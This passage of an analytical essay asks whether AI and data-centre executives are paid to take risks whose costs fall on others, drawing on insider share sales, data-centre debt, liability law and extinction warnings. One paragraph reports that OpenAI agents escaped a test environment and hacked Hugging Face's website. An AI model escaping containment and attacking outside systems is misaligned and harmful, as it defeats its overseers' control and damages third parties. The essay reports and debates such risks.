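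| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None | Nothing to sell | No direct loss if OpenAI's value falls |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Close to $30bn | Any tender offer open to him, or after a listing | Whatever he keeps |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 1.3 billion restricted shares, plus a large ordinary holding | Restricted shares only once he meets the goals | Can lose the award and the value of his ordinary shares |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Yearly share awards, most of a $96.5m package in 2025 | As each award vests, over about three years | Unvested awards and any shares he keeps |

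## Who makes the charge against AI executives, and does it hold?

Few, if any, published critics seem to apply the phrase IBGYBG to AI executives, but several make much the same argument in other words. They disagree about what will go wrong. Some expect investors to lose money on AI data centres. Others worry about accidents that come to light after executives have sold their shares, and still others expect AI to kill everyone.

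The closest match to the phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine a cynic saying that people in the industry work on such AI because they expect someone else to build it if they don't, so "they might as well get rich before they die". Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation has a little truth in it but is overstated.

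### Data centres and their debts

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks the danger is financial and dismisses the idea that AI will turn on humanity. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, he calls the AI boom the latest in a line of "pump-and-dump swindles", in which insiders talk up a share price and sell before it falls. He argues that big technology companies have run out of room to grow and need a new story for investors, while AI companies lose enormous sums and have no way to become profitable. He expects workers and the public to suffer most when the bubble bursts.

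The clearest examples involve the companies that build data centres, not the AI companies that use them. Fermi, a Texas company, plans to build a huge data-centre site with its own power plants. Its stock market listing in October 2025 made two founders, Toby Neugebauer and Griffin Perry, billionaires before it had built any data centres (Callanan and Seligson, 2025, *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*). The company was briefly worth more than $19bn. Then a tenant cancelled a $150m deal, and by April 20, 2026, when Neugebauer had just lost his job as chief executive, Fermi's value had fallen to $3.4bn (Blum, 2026, *Struggling AI power startup Fermi loses its CEO and CFO*).

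Perry sold 11 million shares at the end of March for about $56.3m. Bryce (2026), in *Fermi Isn’t Faltering, It’s Imploding*, counts nearly $68m of sales by four insiders in under three weeks, and asks whether Perry and another of the sellers knew that Neugebauer was leaving. But the insiders sold well below the peak. Perry got just over $5 a share, when Fermi had lost more than 80% of its peak value, and he kept 60.9 million shares, about 85% of his holding, according to MarketBeat's *Fermi (NASDAQ:FRMI) Major Shareholder Griffin Perry Sells 2,000,000 Shares*. By November 23 the price was $2.10, based on figures in Earnings Feed's *FRMI*. Neugebauer's family stake was once worth more than $4.5bn, and Neugebauer (2026), in *Fermi's Co-Founder and Largest Shareholder, Toby Neugebauer*, still described himself as the company's largest shareholder in November.

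This is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. Lock-ups often last about 180 days, and Perry's sales began on the 180th day after the listing, so he may have sold as soon as he could. Whether he gained or lost also depends on the starting date, as it does for the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman. He has lost a fortune since October 2025, but he also received $56m from a company that had no revenue when it listed. If he paid little for his shares, as founders usually do, he came out well ahead.

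Some of the borrowing fits IBGYBG more closely. Two lenders told Callanan and Seligson that developers were asking to borrow more than their projects cost to build, in one case 150% of the cost. A developer who borrowed $150m against a data centre that cost $100m could take out $50m straight away. If the lender had a claim only on the building and its rents, the developer would keep that money even if the tenants never came, so s in the inequality would be zero. The developer who asked for 150% argued that the building would be worth much more once it was earning rent, but it is not clear that any lender agreed.

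Many of these loans will need refinancing in three to five years, when credit may be scarcer. By then the original lender may no longer hold the debt. In *The Subprime Data Center Crisis*, the technology writer Ed Zitron compares the companies that developers set up to own a single data centre to the CDOs of 2008, because they too can slice up their debt and sell it to institutions. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, makes a similar comparison with subprime mortgages, according to Unusual Whales' *Speculative data center debt repackaged for pension funds, echoing subprime, per AFR* (2026).

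Buyers of this debt seem warier than the buyers of mortgage bonds were. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, pays about 7% on most of its debt, which is backed by contracts with creditworthy customers. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 investors wanted 15% to 16% to buy CoreWeave's ordinary bonds. Those investors have noticed the risk, but pension savers whose funds buy such debt may not have.

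The other reply is that demand for AI will justify the spending. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Fortune (2025) that investors now see the big technology companies almost as utilities, and that the previous six months had shown that demand was booming. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had risen 66% in a year. But that figure measures how much companies are spending on chips, and critics question whether they are spending too much. The largest cloud companies can probably absorb a mistake. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) puts their capital spending at about $380bn in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026, and says they are not in financial difficulty. It adds that more of the borrowing is now done by developers who raise money from private lenders, insurers and pension funds.

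Doctorow could be right about the debts even if he is wrong about AI's usefulness, because a useful technology can still ruin the people who paid for it. Much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s telecom boom was eventually used, after many of the companies that laid it had gone bankrupt.

The financial charge is therefore strongest against developers and the people who arrange their loans, since they can be paid before anyone knows whether the project works. It is weaker against the heads of AI companies. Anthropic's founders sold about 1.4% of their shares in the listing, which is a lot of money but too small a share to be much of a "dump". Hoffman (2026), in *AI executives are thinking in centuries*, suggests that these executives look unusually far ahead for people running large companies, and asks whether investors will go along with them.

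### Accidents and misuse

A company can release a model years before anyone discovers that criminals might use it in cyberattacks or that it might do damage nobody intended. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) gives the incident as one reason for the public's growing anxiety about AI. The news came out while OpenAI's leaders were still in their jobs, but a slower harm could emerge after they had left and sold their shares.

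Founders with large unsold stakes have a good reply to this, at least for now. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.4% of a company worth roughly $1.4 trillion. If an accident cost outsiders $100bn and the courts made Anthropic pay all of it, each founder would lose about $1.4bn. They would bear the same share of the harm as they get of the profits, so b and s would be equal.

But that depends on whether the victims can sue and win. If they can't prove that the model caused the harm, or if the developer isn't legally liable, the founders may lose very little. Bad publicity would probably lower the share price, but the drop could be far smaller than the cost of the harm.

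The reply also fails for very large harms. If the accident cost $5 trillion, shareholders could lose at most the $1.4 trillion the company was worth, and the victims would bear the other $3.6 trillion. Harm on this scale is plausible if AI helps someone cause a pandemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world more than $12 trillion in lost output.

The founders' exposure will also shrink as they sell more shares. Lasting control gives them a position and a reputation to lose, but it would also let them keep making risky decisions after selling most of their stake. Altman has no shares in OpenAI to lose, though he could lose his job over a scandal.

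### If the loss includes the executive

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, announced that he was leaving the AI race. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI behave as intended, agreed that people there believe this. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

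Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, even though Fortune (2026) was reporting that the company might list at close to $2 trillion, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the stock. Forlini and others complain that he offered no documents or examples of specific wrongdoing. This is a fair objection to his claim that the companies behave irresponsibly, but it matters less for his claim about what their staff believe, since a senior colleague publicly confirmed it.

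Other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes. If so, their leaders may be misleading people but are not knowingly risking everyone's lives, so critics cannot easily accuse the same executive of both.

If AI executives' warnings of human extinction are sincere, "I'll be gone, you'll be gone" would be literally true in the disaster they describe, and nobody would be left to claw back their pay. But the phrase describes people who expect to enjoy the money afterwards, and these executives would die with everyone else. This might seem to give them a strong reason to be careful.

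The inequality shows why it may not. Suppose an executive cares only about himself and stands to gain $1bn from a decision that raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. He would want $50m to accept a 1% risk of death, which values his own life at $5bn. If everyone else's life is valued at $10m, close to the figure US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the total loss L for 8 billion people is $80,000 trillion, and the executive's share s is about one part in 16 million.

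| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the executive gains, bF | | $1bn |
| His own expected loss, psL | 1% × $5bn | $50m |
| Everyone's expected loss, pL | 1% × $80,000 trillion | $800 trillion |

He goes ahead because his gain is 20 times his own expected loss. The expected loss to everyone is several times the world's annual output. Even though he has staked everything he has, including his life, his share of that loss is tiny, so the problem is mainly an externality. Longer vesting would not change this calculation, because it involves no delay.

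A short horizon is also a poor explanation if executives expect the catastrophe soon. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away. Anyone who expected to die in 2030 would have little time to spend the money, and some of the Amodeis' RSUs may not have vested by then.

These executives' beliefs are also harder to infer than the bankers' were. Cheng and colleagues could infer what bankers believed from what they did with their homes, but someone who expects extinction has no reason to sell shares, since cash would be worthless too.

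### Why else would they build it?

Real executives presumably care about other people, and even the selfish one in the example would refuse if he thought his decision raised the risk by more than 20 percentage points. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. If Amodei's company alone decided whether to take that risk, self-interest might be enough to stop someone in his position.

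But if his company's rivals will go ahead anyway, dropping out might lower the total risk only from 25% to 24%, and the personal cost of staying in is back to $50m. Staying could even seem right if his company is more careful than its rivals. Elon Musk gave a version of this reasoning in June 2025. He said he had held back on AI because of the danger, then concluded that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

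Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the race is the real motive. Some AI researchers now say they do this work because China would otherwise get there first, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. They add that someone who truly feared both outcomes would at least talk about a treaty. Executives have since started to do something close to this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes industry leaders urging governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. The companies have not slowed down in the meantime, which we would expect if executives feel trapped in a race, but also if they mainly want to appear worried.

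Some executives may sincerely think the risk is worth taking. Amodei emphasized the other side of his estimate, a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty could accept those odds without thinking about pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a symptom of an industry that has grown used to extreme danger. They point out that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They also suspect that many AI leaders only half believe their own warnings and have never pictured the deaths of people they know.

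This kind of self-deception can be fatal to the person who engages in it. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded petrol, insisted that the lead was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. The founders of AI companies are also an unrepresentative group. Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke to many of them before they started their companies, say that the people who took the danger most seriously didn't start one. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed opponents, but their judgement fits what Cheng and colleagues found about bankers, who also seem to have believed in what they were selling.

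Money matters least in explaining Altman, who has no direct stake in OpenAI. He has fame, influence over a technology that governments care about, and a chance to shape the future. Yudkowsky and Soares think status and power also tempt researchers, along with salaries that can reach seven figures. The gain F in the inequality can include all of this. But an executive's power lasts only as long as the job, which is a reason to stay, whereas the banker in IBGYBG is ready to leave.

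### What could change the incentives

Most proposals to reform executives' pay come from people writing about banks and other large companies, but some would carry over to AI. In *Reforming Executive Compensation*, Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano (2009) proposed requiring executives to hold the shares they receive as pay until at least two years after leaving. At an AI company, this would help with losses to investors and with accidents that take a few years to emerge. The rule would also have to cover founders' original shares, which are worth far more than their recent pay, and it would not affect Altman.

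Bebchuk and colleagues recommended clawback for bankers, which means recovering pay they have already received. A rule like the one for British banks could let AI companies recover pay from earlier years after a safety incident. It might also give executives a reason to hide incidents, so it would work better alongside outside inspectors and a duty to report incidents.

Some companies link pay to safety directly. Microsoft has tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals since 2024. This might make managers focus more on preventing accidents, but it would barely affect a founder whose wealth is nearly all in shares they already own.

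Legal liability would affect founders by lowering the value of those shares. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill is aimed at accidents and may do less about deliberate misuse. It also could not make a company pay more than it has.

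Insurance can cover some of that gap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to check the company's precautions and charge more if they are poor. No insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed civilisation, so Weil also wants courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an accident does $10m of damage, and the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $1bn, and a court could add roughly that amount to the damages while the company still exists to pay them. But someone has to estimate the probability, and a catastrophe might come without any smaller accident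 first.

None of these measures would stop an executive who sincerely believes the risk is small, or who thinks rivals will build the technology anyway. Besides changing incentives, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, want a globally coordinated halt to the race, with no veto for the companies. A halt would not depend on what executives believe or how they are paid, but governments would have to agree on it and enforce it in every country that could build such AI.
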